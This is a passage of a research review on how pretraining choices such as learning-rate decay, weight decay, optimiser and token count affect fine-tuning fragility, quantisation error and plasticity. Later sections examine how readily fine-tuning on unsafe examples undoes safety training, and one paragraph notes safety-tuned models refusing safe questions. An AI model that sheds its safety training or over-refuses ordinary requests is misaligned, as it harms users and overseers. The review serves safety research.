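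To see when models become sharp, Rofin and colleagues added slight random noise to the weights of public checkpoints and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. They confirmed on a 14M Pythia model that this measure of sharpness tracks the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Sharpness rose as the learning rate fell in the models they tested. But in most of them the learning rate falls gradually during training, so its effect can't be separated from that of the token count.

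SmolLM3, a 3B model from Hugging Face, and the 8B model Apertus are more informative because they were trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowers it only in a final phase. Sharpness stayed flat through trillions of tokens at the constant rate, then jumped when the rate began to fall. When SmolLM3 checkpoints were fine-tuned for 500 steps each, forgetting jumped at the same point. The rotation of the representations also stayed level during the constant phase and rose sharply in the final one.

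This is strong evidence about timing, but every checkpoint got the same number of fine-tuning steps at the same learning rate, so some of the forgetting may come from excess fine-tuning.

The other weakness is that a direct test of whether learning-rate decay raises sharpness did not find the expected effect. Rofin and colleagues resumed pretraining from a SmolLM3 checkpoint for 2,000 steps, or about 4B tokens. One run kept the learning rate constant, and the other lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps. They expected sharpness to rise only in the second run, but it followed a similar path in both and, if anything, fell slightly. They suggest that the run was too short or that switching to a different pretraining dataset disturbed it, and they acknowledge that their evidence does not establish causality.

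### Changing the schedule while keeping the tokens fixed

A better test of learning-rate decay is to train several models on the same number of tokens with different schedules. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did this with 1B and 8B models. They trained some at a constant learning rate to the end of pretraining and the others on one of three common schedules that lower the rate to zero or to a tenth of its peak. They then fine-tuned every model on instruction data and chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each.

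Some runs included mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality text. The table gives the average benchmark score of the models trained with a constant learning rate, in points relative to the best schedule with any decay.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
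| 1B on 2T tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B on 2T tokens, then 500B of mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The models trained with a constant learning rate were worse before fine-tuning and better after it in all six comparisons. The advantage after fine-tuning was only about a point, so its consistency is more persuasive than any single result. The advantage also held at 2,000 tokens per parameter, well into the overtrained range. In the 1B models, learning-rate decay left the trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, about two to three times as high. Across the schedules, sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning, though the correlation of −0.71 comes from only a few models.

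Watts and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule in smaller steps. They pretrained 60M models on 192B tokens, or 3,200 tokens per parameter, and fine-tuned them on StarCoder. Higher peak learning rates gave a better trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities, even when the rate was too high for the best pretraining loss. Shorter annealing also helped. Annealing for 20% of pretraining gave the best base model, but 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best results after fine-tuning.

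Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) is an optimiser that steers pretraining towards flatter regions of the loss. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns the weights to their starting point and applies that gradient. Because SAM computes two gradients per step, it roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

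For the 60M model trained on 192B tokens, fine-tuning on StarCoder raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 with the standard optimiser, AdamW, and by 0.1 with SAM, 80% less forgetting at the same StarCoder loss. The gap between the optimisers widened as pretraining grew from 12B to 192B tokens. SAM's advantage was smallest on the instruction dataset Tülu-3, perhaps because its text is closer to the pretraining data.

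Watts and colleagues found that models trained with SAM forgot less than models trained with AdamW, even when both had the same pretraining loss. This suggests that SAM doesn't help only by slowing learning, which would be equivalent to stopping AdamW early. Using SAM only during annealing, the last 10% of pretraining, kept much of the benefit and added about 10% more compute. This supports the idea that much of the fragility develops late in pretraining.

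The largest test took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4T tokens, and trained it for another 50B with either SAM or the ordinary recipe. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model had a slightly lower average benchmark score, 42.9 against 43.2. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, it had forgotten 31% less than the ordinary-recipe model. It forgot 22% less after fine-tuning on another mathematics set and 35% less on Tülu-3, but no less on MusicPile, a music dataset. So a model trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter can become less fragile when its training is extended by little more than 1%, which would be hard to explain if fragility depended only on the token count.

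### Quantisation as another change to the weights

Quantisation, like fine-tuning, changes a model's weights. It stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and often makes the model run faster. With 4 bits, each weight has to be rounded to one of only 16 values, which are scaled separately for each small group of weights. As with the random noise in Springer and colleagues' experiments, this rounding changes the weights without teaching the model a new task.

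Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, set out the pattern before the work on OLMo-1B appeared. They trained models of 30M to 220M parameters on 1.5B to 26B tokens, up to nearly 900 tokens per parameter, and quantised them afterwards. The increase in loss was larger for models trained on more data and smaller for larger models. They fitted it with

δ = C · (D^0.51 / N^0.34) · e^(−P/0.59)

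where D is the number of pretraining tokens, N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits per weight after quantisation, and C is a constant. By this fit, doubling the tokens multiplies the damage by about 1.4, and removing one bit multiplies it by about 5.4. The pattern also appeared with two other quantisation methods, including simple rounding.

The formula implies that, much as with fine-tuning, there is a point beyond which further pretraining makes the quantised model worse. Each additional bit of precision multiplies the amount of data needed to reach that point by about 5.4, and at 8 bits the amount is unrealistically large. For models trained far above 1,000 tokens per parameter, Kumar and colleagues expect the effect to become noticeable at around 5 bits and to dominate below that. They warn that the fitted constants depend on the architecture and dataset, so the overall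 trend is more reliable than the fitted values.

They suspected that sharpness was the cause, though they labelled that section speculative. They also repeated the experiment on the 30M model with a linear learning-rate schedule instead of the original cosine one, and the damage still grew with the number of training tokens. But both schedules lower the rate throughout the run, so this did not rule out learning-rate decay as the cause.

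In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that learning-rate decay is the main cause of the rise in quantisation error. They quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six open model projects, with up to 32B parameters and 15T training tokens. SmolLM3's error rose early in training, stayed roughly level through about 10T tokens (about 3,300 per parameter) at a constant learning rate, and then spiked as the rate fell. The OLMo 2 models' error rose slowly while their learning rate fell gradually, then sharply during the steep final decay. OLMo 2's developers also switched to higher-quality data for that final phase, which could have contributed.

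The team avoided that problem in its own training runs. It trained a 160M-parameter model at a constant learning rate on up to 100B tokens, branching off at several points to decay the rate. The branches ended at about 10B to 100B tokens, or roughly 60 to 600 tokens per parameter, and all had similar quantisation error after the decay. Sharpness and the trace of the Hessian rose along with the error during the decay.

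Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then repeated part of Kumar's experiment with two schedules. The error grew with the number of training tokens under the cosine schedule, as Kumar had found. Under warmup-stable-decay, it did not grow for the 160M model and grew more slowly for a 70M one. Higher peak learning rates also reduced the error, sometimes with no loss of quality before quantisation. Changes in weight decay had a smaller effect. The effect of peak learning rate also held for a 7B OLMo 2 model trained on 300B tokens.

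They found that averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints from a constant-rate run gives some of the benefit of annealing without the fragility. Averaging smooths out noise much as a falling learning rate does. The averaged 160M model was worse than the annealed models at full precision, but it had a lower loss than any of them after 3-bit quantisation.

In Watts and colleagues' OLMo-2-1B experiment, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also reduced the benchmark performance lost to 4-bit quantisation by 40%. The same methods reduce damage from both quantisation and fine-tuning, which suggests that the two kinds of damage share a cause in the base model's weights.

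Quantisation error also keeps changing after pretraining. In SmolLM3, training on longer documents reduced it, but a mid-training stage on reasoning data raised it considerably. Instruction tuning and preference training then lowered it again. So a base model's fragility is only a rough guide to the finished assistant's.

### Weighing tokens against the schedule

The learning-rate schedule affects how much models forget. Models trained on the same number of tokens forgot different amounts when researchers changed the peak rate, the length of annealing, or whether the rate decayed at all. SmolLM3's fragility also changed little over trillions of tokens until its learning rate fell.

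Among the small models that Springer and colleagues annealed to zero, those trained on more tokens were more sensitive, even though all finished at the same learning rate. This is the main evidence that the number of training tokens also matters. A schedule explanation in which the final learning rate alone determines sharpness can't account for it.

But two runs with the same final learning rate can differ in how long they spend at low rates. A cosine schedule that ends at zero spends roughly the last fifth of the run below a tenth of its peak rate. That is less than 1B tokens in a 4B-token run and about 26B in a 128B-token run. If sharpness takes time to rise towards the higher limit that low rates allow, the longer run will end sharper even though both schedules have the same shape. This is an inference, but it would explain why the effect of token count is clear under cosine schedules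 and weak or absent when the learning rate stays constant for most of the run.

The peak learning rate can also differ between runs. Watts and colleagues chose the peak that gave the lowest pretraining loss for each token budget, as a developer would. For the 60M model it was 0.001 at 12B tokens, 0.0006 at 48B and 0.0003 at 192B. Their own experiments show that lower peaks increase forgetting, so the lower peak probably explains part of the growing fragility in their longer runs and part of the widening gap between SAM and AdamW. If longer runs generally work best with lower learning rates, overtrained models will tend to be fragile in practice even if the extra tokens themselves don't cause the fragility.

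A newer experiment suggests that the number of pretraining tokens matters beyond giving the learning rate more time to take effect. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser used in some variant for large models including Kimi K2. They pretrained models of 30M to 600M parameters on 150M to 154B tokens, all with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Muon gave the lower pretraining loss at every token budget. It also did better after fine-tuning when pretraining was short, but AdamW overtook it as the number of pretraining tokens grew. On a mathematics dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the 30M model and at 10 for the 600M model.

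The tuned peak learning rate could again have varied with the token budget, but the reversal remained when Li and colleagues chose pretraining settings for the best result after fine-tuning instead of the lowest pretraining loss. So even under one shape of schedule, the effect of token count on how well a model withstands fine-tuning depends on the optimiser. However, a change in the two optimisers' ranking does not show that models trained with either one become more fragile in absolute terms.

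Li and colleagues explain the reversal through the model's outputs instead of its curvature. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score. Their margin-to-spread ratio is the gap between the correct token's score and the average wrong one, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong scores. If the correct token scores 12 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the ratio is 4. If random noise as large as that standard deviation is then added to every score, their formula guarantees that on average at least 84% of the wrong tokens stay below the correct one, compared with at least 57% for a ratio of 2.

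In their language models, Muon had the higher ratio at small token budgets and AdamW at large ones. They also proved a similar trend for a much simpler network after a single training step, using plain gradient descent in place of AdamW. The ratio correlates strongly with robustness to noise in the weights, so it and sharpness may measure the same fragility.

The evidence suggests that learning-rate decay is the larger cause and that the number of training tokens has a smaller, less certain effect. The case is strongest for quantisation, where Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues annealed one model from several points in training and found similar error each time. For fine-tuning, the best evidence that token count matters separately comes from models below 100M parameters.

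For safety research, reporting the learning-rate schedule is therefore as important as reporting the token count. A checkpoint from mid-run, before the learning rate has fallen, will probably forget less under fine-tuning than the finished model, so comparing the two can't show whether extra tokens make refusals easier to remove. A fairer comparison would branch from several points in a constant-rate run, lower the learning rate over the same number of tokens in each branch, and then give every branch the same safety training before trying to remove it.

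## Learning new tasks at 20 and at 140 tokens per parameter

The experiments on sharpness mostly measured what a model loses in fine-tuning. Safety training also depends on what the model learns, because a base model must learn to refuse before it can keep or lose that behavior. Researchers call the ability to learn new tasks plasticity, and they usually measure it by fine-tuning a pretrained model on a new task and testing it on that task. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) did this for twelve tasks, with models pretrained at 20 and at 140 tokens per parameter. One of the tasks was safety training, so this is one of the few experiments that measure a safety outcome at two pretraining lengths.

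### Two meanings of plasticity

The idea comes from continual learning, where a network learns a long series of tasks one after another. Psychologists described loss of plasticity in artificial networks around 2000. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated it at scale by training image classifiers on thousands of tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, and each test covered only the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower the score. On early tasks the networks reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear model, and at some learning rates they did worse. Networks trained with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

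*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found the same loss in GPT-style models with over 100M parameters trained on real text. The loss also seemed to affect models pretrained for a long time on one unchanging dataset. The paper tentatively concludes that increasing model size delays the loss but does not prevent it. Weights tended to grow as models lost plasticity, which fits Dohare and colleagues' finding that keeping weights small helps.

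Papers on long pretraining use "plasticity" in two conflicting ways. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, models with long pretraining lose plasticity, meaning that they adapt less efficiently to new data. By that standard, the last OLMo-1B checkpoint of Springer and colleagues was less plastic than earlier ones, because it followed instructions less well after instruction tuning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* describes overtrained models as "shifted towards plasticity", because they learn new features and forget old ones more readily. Both descriptions can be true of the same model, because its internal features may change a lot during fine-tuning and still produce poor answers. Rofin and colleagues, who use the word in the second way, reported the loss on the fine-tuning examples and deliberately left out performance on new examples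 of the task, so their results do not show that overtrained models end up better at what they are taught. It is clearer to keep "plasticity" for performance on the new task, as Han and colleagues do, and to call the change in features "feature drift".

### What weight decay does

Because L2 regularisation had preserved plasticity in image models, Han and colleagues tested its close relative in language-model pretraining, weight decay. At every training step, the AdamW optimiser first shrinks each weight slightly towards zero and then applies the gradient update:

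θ̂ = θ − γλθ = (1 − γλ)θ

θ(new) = θ̂ − γ · m / (√v + ε)

θ is the weight, γ is the learning rate, and λ is the weight decay coefficient, which many developers set to 0.1. The second line is the ordinary update, where m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

OLMo-2-1B had a peak learning rate of 0.0004, so at λ = 0.1 weight decay shrinks a weight by only 0.004% per step. A weight that received no gradient would take about 17,300 steps to halve at that rate, and about 1,730 steps at λ = 1.0. Weights that the data keep reinforcing stay large, while the contribution of older updates fades.

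The effect of a given λ therefore depends on the length of the run. The 20-tokens-per-parameter run of OLMo-2-1B lasted about 14,300 steps, less than one halving time at the default decay. The 140-tokens-per-parameter run lasted about 100,000 steps, nearly six halving times. This rough calculation ignores changes in the learning rate, but it suggests that a longer run needs a smaller coefficient. That agrees with earlier work on scaling, which found that the weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss falls as tokens per parameter rise.

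### Reasoning tasks at the two ratios

Han and colleagues pretrained two families of models, one with Meta's Llama 2 architecture and one with the OLMo 2 architecture, and varied only the weight decay within each group. They then fine-tuned the models on six datasets of worked solutions, covering mathematics, medicine, biomedical research, reading comprehension and general knowledge. The last column of the table shows which weight decay gave the best average accuracy across the six datasets.

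| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Decay values pretrained | Lowest pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-style 0.5B | 10B | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-style 1B | 20B | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-style 4B | 80B | 20 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 30B | 20 | 11 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 210B | 140 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In every group, the best starting point for fine-tuning had a higher weight decay than the default. In four of the five groups, it also had a higher decay than the model with the lowest pretraining loss. The exception is the 4B model, for which the team tried only decays of 0, 0.1 and 1.0. But the largest values, up to 10, badly damaged the Llama-style base models. Higher decay also helped on five tests of language understanding and common sense.

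At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer loses almost nothing by choosing the more plastic model. Before fine-tuning, the OLMo models with decay of 0.1 and 1.0 averaged 49% and 50% on those five tests, and the smaller Llama-style models were just as close. At 140 tokens per parameter there is a real conflict:

| Weight decay, OLMo-2-1B at 140 | Pretraining loss | Average accuracy before fine-tuning | Rank after fine-tuning on reasoning |
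|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% | third |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% | first |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% | second |

The model with a weight decay of 1.0 learned less from pretraining, with a perplexity of about 15.0 compared with 13.6 at the default, yet it did better than the default model after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues write that weight decay does not seem to affect the base models' accuracy, but the drop from 61% to 56% contradicts this for the longer training run.

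A developer who tunes weight decay for pretraining loss would choose about 0.6 for the short OLMo run and 0.1 for the long one. The lower weight decay would make the model from the long run less plastic than it could have been, apart from any effect of the extra tokens. The peak learning rate raises the same problem, since the value that gives the lowest loss also falls in longer runs and leaves the model more fragile.

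The evidence at 20 tokens per parameter is much stronger than at 140. For the short OLMo run, the team also varied the pretraining learning rate. In a separate test, they fine-tuned 216 models with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay. Higher weight decay in pretraining kept its advantage throughout. At 140 there are only four models, all fine-tuned with one recipe. Using a single recipe matters because the best fine-tuning learning rate can change with pretraining length, as it did in the experiments of Springer and colleagues.

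The default model at 140 tokens per parameter also came from another project. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) had trained it for *Train Once, Answer All*, which changed 1.8% of the training data to run ten experiments at once. The new text included answers to benchmark questions, synthetic mathematics problems and passages designed to plant backdoors. They found that the changes had little effect on overall performance. Replacing ordinary text would, if anything, raise the pretraining loss, so it probably does not explain why this model had the lowest loss. But the changes could have affected its fine-tuning results, and every comparison with the default at 140 depends on this one model. The results at 140 agree with the cleaner ones at 20, which makes it more likely that weight decay is responsible.

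Han and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations and weights for an explanation. With more weight decay, a simple linear classifier could read a text's sentiment or topic more accurately from the representations, so fine-tuning may have had less left to learn. The gap between how well the models fitted their training text and how well they fitted unseen text also narrowed. A weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the effective rank of the matrices that determine which tokens the model relates to each other, so fewer independent directions carried most of their effect. The team acknowledges that these are correlations and that any of them could be a side effect.

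### What the comparison can show about pretraining length

Only OLMo-2-1B appears at both ratios, so the experiment can't separate an effect of length from a peculiarity of that model. The learning-rate schedule also changed, from a cosine schedule that ended at a tenth of the peak rate in the short runs to one that held the rate steady and then lowered it to zero in the long runs. The matrix ranks are some evidence that this change may matter. At the default decay, the rank was generally lower at 140 tokens per parameter than at 20, but it was high again in the Allen Institute's finished OLMo-2-1B, which had far more pretraining than either and a cosine schedule. The number of tokens alone would not easily explain a fall followed by a rise, and Han and colleagues suspect the schedule.

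The experiment shows that higher weight decay helps at both pretraining lengths and that the best value tested was lower in the longer run, but it doesn't show whether longer pretraining makes models less plastic. The only values tested above the default at 140 tokens per parameter were 0.3 and 1.0, so the true optimum there could be somewhat above or below 0.3.

A ratio of 140 is also modest compared with those of many released small models, which are in the thousands. The finished OLMo-2-1B was trained on 4T tokens, or about 2,700 per parameter by Han and colleagues' count of 1.5B parameters. OLMo-1B's turning point came at about 2,500. Han and colleagues suggest that the best decay for fine-tuning may keep falling in longer runs, but they call this an extrapolation. They add that for heavily overtrained models, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than the gain in plasticity.

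### Safety training at both ratios

The safety data came from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, used GPT-3.5 to turn them into instructions and write safe replies, and checked the replies by hand. Most of the replies were refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions was enough to make the replies of LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on the mixture, substantially less harmful.

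Han and colleagues repeated the procedure on their own base models, adding 300, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones. They then gave each model 100 malicious instructions. A model that Bianchi and colleagues had trained on human ratings scored each reply from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (very harmful).

In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, a summary of their work, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) report that weight decay improved plasticity in all cases, including safety training. Here, improved plasticity means lower harmfulness scores after the same safety training, at both 20 and 140 tokens per parameter. The paper's appendix only plots the scores, with one plot for each of the five groups of models, and gives no numerical values, so the direction of the effect is better documented than its size.

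This is direct evidence that a pretraining setting affects how well safety training works, including in models trained past compute-optimal. It is weaker evidence about pretraining length, because the safety comparison has the same single model at both ratios, the same change of schedule and the same borrowed default model. It also gives researchers a reason to report weight decay, because a small research model that responds less well to safety training than a deployed one may differ from it in weight decay as well as in size and training tokens.

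A low harmfulness score can also have more than one cause. A weak model that gives a harmless but useless reply to a malicious request could score as well as one that refuses. Or a model may have learned to refuse too much. After training on 2,000 safety examples, Bianchi and colleagues' LLaMA model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe questions, such as where to shoot a photo. Han and colleagues used only malicious instructions in their safety test, so it can't show whether the more plastic models learned to recognise harmful requests better or just refused more often.

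They also did not try to undo the safety training. A base model that learns refusals easily might also unlearn them easily when someone fine-tunes it on harmful examples. The reasoning experiments give some grounds for this concern. After fine-tuning, the more plastic models still tended to score higher on the general tests, but in some cases their accuracy had dropped more.

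## TinyLlama: how fast safety training is undone

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how easily further fine-tuning undoes safety training. They took checkpoints from the pretraining of TinyLlama, a 1.1B model trained on 3T tokens, and fine-tuned them on safe replies, then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. Checkpoints with more pretraining lost the safe behaviour faster at first. This is the most direct published test of whether longer pretraining makes safety training easier to undo, but a newer experiment on OLMo-2-1B, designed for a different purpose, suggests the opposite.

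### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues use "elasticity" to mean a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour when it is trained further. They divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour during safety training. Rebound is a safety-trained model's quick return to its pretrained behaviour when it is fine-tuned in the opposite direction. The more safety training the model has had, the faster it returns.

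To test for resistance, the team fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They collected each checkpoint's replies to new prompts, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' replies (forward) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' replies (reverse). If models resist fine-tuning, reverse training should be easier and have a lower training loss. The table gives four of the 27 comparisons.

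| Model | Fine-tuning data | Checkpoints | Reverse loss | Forward loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | General instructions (Alpaca) | 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Llama 3 8B | Safe replies (BeaverTails) | 1 and 3 | 0.2277 | 0.2709 |
| Llama 2 7B | Safe replies (BeaverTails) | 1 and 3 | 0.2845 | 0.2883 |
| Llama 2 7B | Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

The reverse loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, although some of the gaps were tiny. However, the two directions use different target texts, and if earlier checkpoints write simpler replies, those replies would be easier for any model to learn. The later checkpoint also came from further fine-tuning of the earlier one, so the lower loss may reflect a return to something learned recently rather than a special tendency to return to pretraining.

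The rebound test is closer to what happens when someone tries to remove a model's safety training. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe replies from BeaverTails, a dataset in which people labelled replies to harmful questions as safe or unsafe. They then fine-tuned each version on 100 to 2,000 unsafe replies. A "cost model", trained to rate how harmful a reply is, scored the models' replies. In a similar test on IMDb film reviews, they trained the models to continue a review positively and then negatively, and a sentiment classifier measured the share of positive continuations.

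Models with more safe or positive training started with better scores, but they dropped faster after a small amount of opposite training and ended up with worse scores than the other models. The decline slowed after the initial drop. The worse final scores are stronger evidence for rebound than the faster drop, since a model that starts higher has further to fall.

Rebound also appeared when the team reversed the order, training first on negative reviews and then on positive ones, so the effect is not specific to safety. In sentiment tests, it still appeared when the team replaced ordinary fine-tuning in the second stage with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two replies.

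### The compression argument

Ji and colleagues explain elasticity by treating a language model as a program for compressing text. With a suitable code, a token that the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. The average number of bits per token is the training loss in different units, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well.

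In their theory, each dataset is a tree whose paths are the possible responses, and each branch has a weight equal to the share of responses that follow it. A model of limited size can learn only the top layers of the tree. A model trained on several datasets learns a single merged tree, in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size:

p(merged) = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

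D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the safety data, D₃ is the data from a later disturbance, such as unsafe examples, and |D| is the size of a dataset. The ratio k = |D₁|/|D₂| is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂| is very small. The team also assumes that the probabilities of responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are much more common than the rest. Their theorem gives the effect of a small increase in l:

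change in fit to safety data ≈ constant × k × change in fit to pretraining data

Each dataset's fit therefore worsens in inverse proportion to its size. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, with pretraining data as the stiff spring and safety data as the soft one. The same force acts on both, so a spring 100 times stiffer stretches a hundredth as far.

TinyLlama would be compute-optimal at 22B tokens. If its developers then used 2.2M tokens of safety data, k, the ratio of pretraining tokens to safety tokens, would be 10,000. Pretraining on 2.2T tokens with the same safety data would raise k to 1,000,000. If the constant is set to 1, a disturbance would change the fit to safety data 10,000 times as much as the fit to pretraining data after the shorter run, and 1,000,000 times as much after the longer one.

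That sounds as if the longer run makes safety training a hundred times more fragile, but the theorem only compares the two changes with each other. The formulas in the paper's appendix also give each change separately. For large k, the change in fit to safety data is proportional to 1/k, and the change in fit to pretraining data is proportional to 1/k². Suppose, with an invented starting value, that a small set of unsafe examples changes the fit to safety data by 0.01 after the short run:

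| | k = 10,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fit to safety data | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Change in fit to pretraining data | 0.000001 | 0.0000000001 |
| Ratio of the two | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The ratio rises a hundredfold, but the change in fit to safety data falls a hundredfold because the same unsafe examples make up a smaller share of a mixture with much more pretraining text. So the theory predicts that longer pretraining makes the damage smaller, though more concentrated on the safety data. Ji and colleagues report that TinyLlama loses its safe behaviour faster when it has been trained for longer, which the theory does not predict.

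*Language Models Resist Alignment* is also inconsistent about signs. Its measure of fit is a constant minus the compressed length, so a higher value should mean better compression, but Ji and colleagues interpret the increase in their theorem as a worse fit. The theorem therefore does not clearly establish that unsafe data worsens the fit to safety data at all.

The largest gap between the theory and real training is that a merged tree would be the same whether the model saw the unsafe examples first, in the middle or last. Real models depend heavily on what they learned most recently, which is why a few hundred examples can undo safety training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that even within pretraining, the same safety text protected refusals better when it came last.

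The theorem also requires the disturbance to be much smaller than the safety data. Some experiments meet this condition, such as 10,000 safe examples followed by 100 unsafe ones, but others don't, such as 1,000 safe examples followed by 2,000 unsafe ones. These weaknesses matter beyond the original paper because later work, such as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), uses the elasticity framework to explain why safety training is fragile. The experimental results could still be right even if the theory doesn't explain them.

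### Larger models and longer pretraining

Ji and colleagues repeated the rebound test on Qwen models with 0.5B, 4B and 7B parameters. The larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. A 72B Qwen model also showed rebound in an additional sentiment test.

The theorem does not explain this result, because its final formula has no term for the number of parameters. The result also does not show that rebound grows with tokens per parameter. If Alibaba trained all three models on the same amount of text, as it later did with Qwen3, the 7B model had about a fourteenth as many tokens per parameter as the 0.5B model, so rebound grew as tokens per parameter fell.

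Because TinyLlama's developers released checkpoints from a single run, the researchers used it to test the effect of pretraining length. They first compared checkpoints at 2.0T, 2.5T and 3.0T tokens on both safety and sentiment, then added 0.1T, 0.5T and 1.0T on sentiment alone. Within each group, checkpoints with more pretraining declined faster at first. In the group added later, their decline also slowed more afterwards.

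According to *TinyLlama* (2024), the learning rate followed a cosine schedule from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁵. The table gives its estimated value at each checkpoint, assuming the schedule covered the whole 3T-token run.

| Checkpoint | Tokens per parameter | Estimated learning rate | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1T | 90 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Sentiment |
| 0.5T | 450 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | Sentiment |
| 1.0T | 910 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Sentiment |
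| 2.0T | 1,800 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | Sentiment and safety |
| 2.5T | 2,300 | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | Sentiment and safety |
| 3.0T | 2,700 | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ | Sentiment and safety |

All of these checkpoints were trained past the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The earliest was trained at more than four times that ratio, and the three in the safety test at about 90 to 140 times. The safety test therefore compares heavily overtrained models with each other and can't show how a compute-optimal model would behave.

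The falling learning rate is a serious problem for the safety result. Between 2.0T and 3.0T tokens, training data rose by half while the learning rate fell by about two thirds. In other experiments, models became more fragile as the learning rate fell, so the schedule alone could explain the faster loss of safe behaviour. The early group is a better test of the effect of token count, because tokens rose tenfold between 0.1T and 1.0T while the learning rate fell by only about a fifth. The trend appeared there too, which is some evidence that the schedule doesn't explain everything. But the early group was tested only on film reviews, and findings about a tendency to write cheerful text may not apply to refusals.

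Later checkpoints are also more capable, so they may learn both the safe and the unsafe replies faster, without any special tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour. Separating these two explanations would require a second stage that does not teach unsafe behaviour directly, such as fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. If later checkpoints still lost their safety training faster, faster learning of unsafe replies would be a less likely explanation.

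The safety scores add to the doubt because the cost model, like the model that scored replies for Han and colleagues, can't tell a refusal from a harmless but useless reply. The paper also reports its results only in charts, without numbers for the rate of decline, and all the evidence on pretraining length comes from one 1.1B model. Ji and colleagues say that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically across pretraining and alignment.

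### An explanation based on narrow safety data

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested rebound again and proposed a different explanation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on safe replies, then on unsafe ones, using 8,192 examples in each stage. Both models quickly returned to their original safety rate, however long the first stage had lasted. Models trained first to give harmful advice and then on good advice also returned quickly to normal. These results confirm that fine-tuned behaviour is easy to reverse, but give less support to the claim that more safety training speeds up the reversal.

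In their theory, the strength of rebound depends on how narrow the model's replies have become. In its simplest form, which ignores how training on one text affects others, the rebound term is

R = −P(safe) · Σs² + P(unsafe) · Σu²

P(safe) is the probability that the model gives a safe reply. The values s are the probabilities of each possible next token when the reply turns out safe, and the values u are those probabilities when it turns out unsafe. A negative R means a push towards unsafe behaviour.

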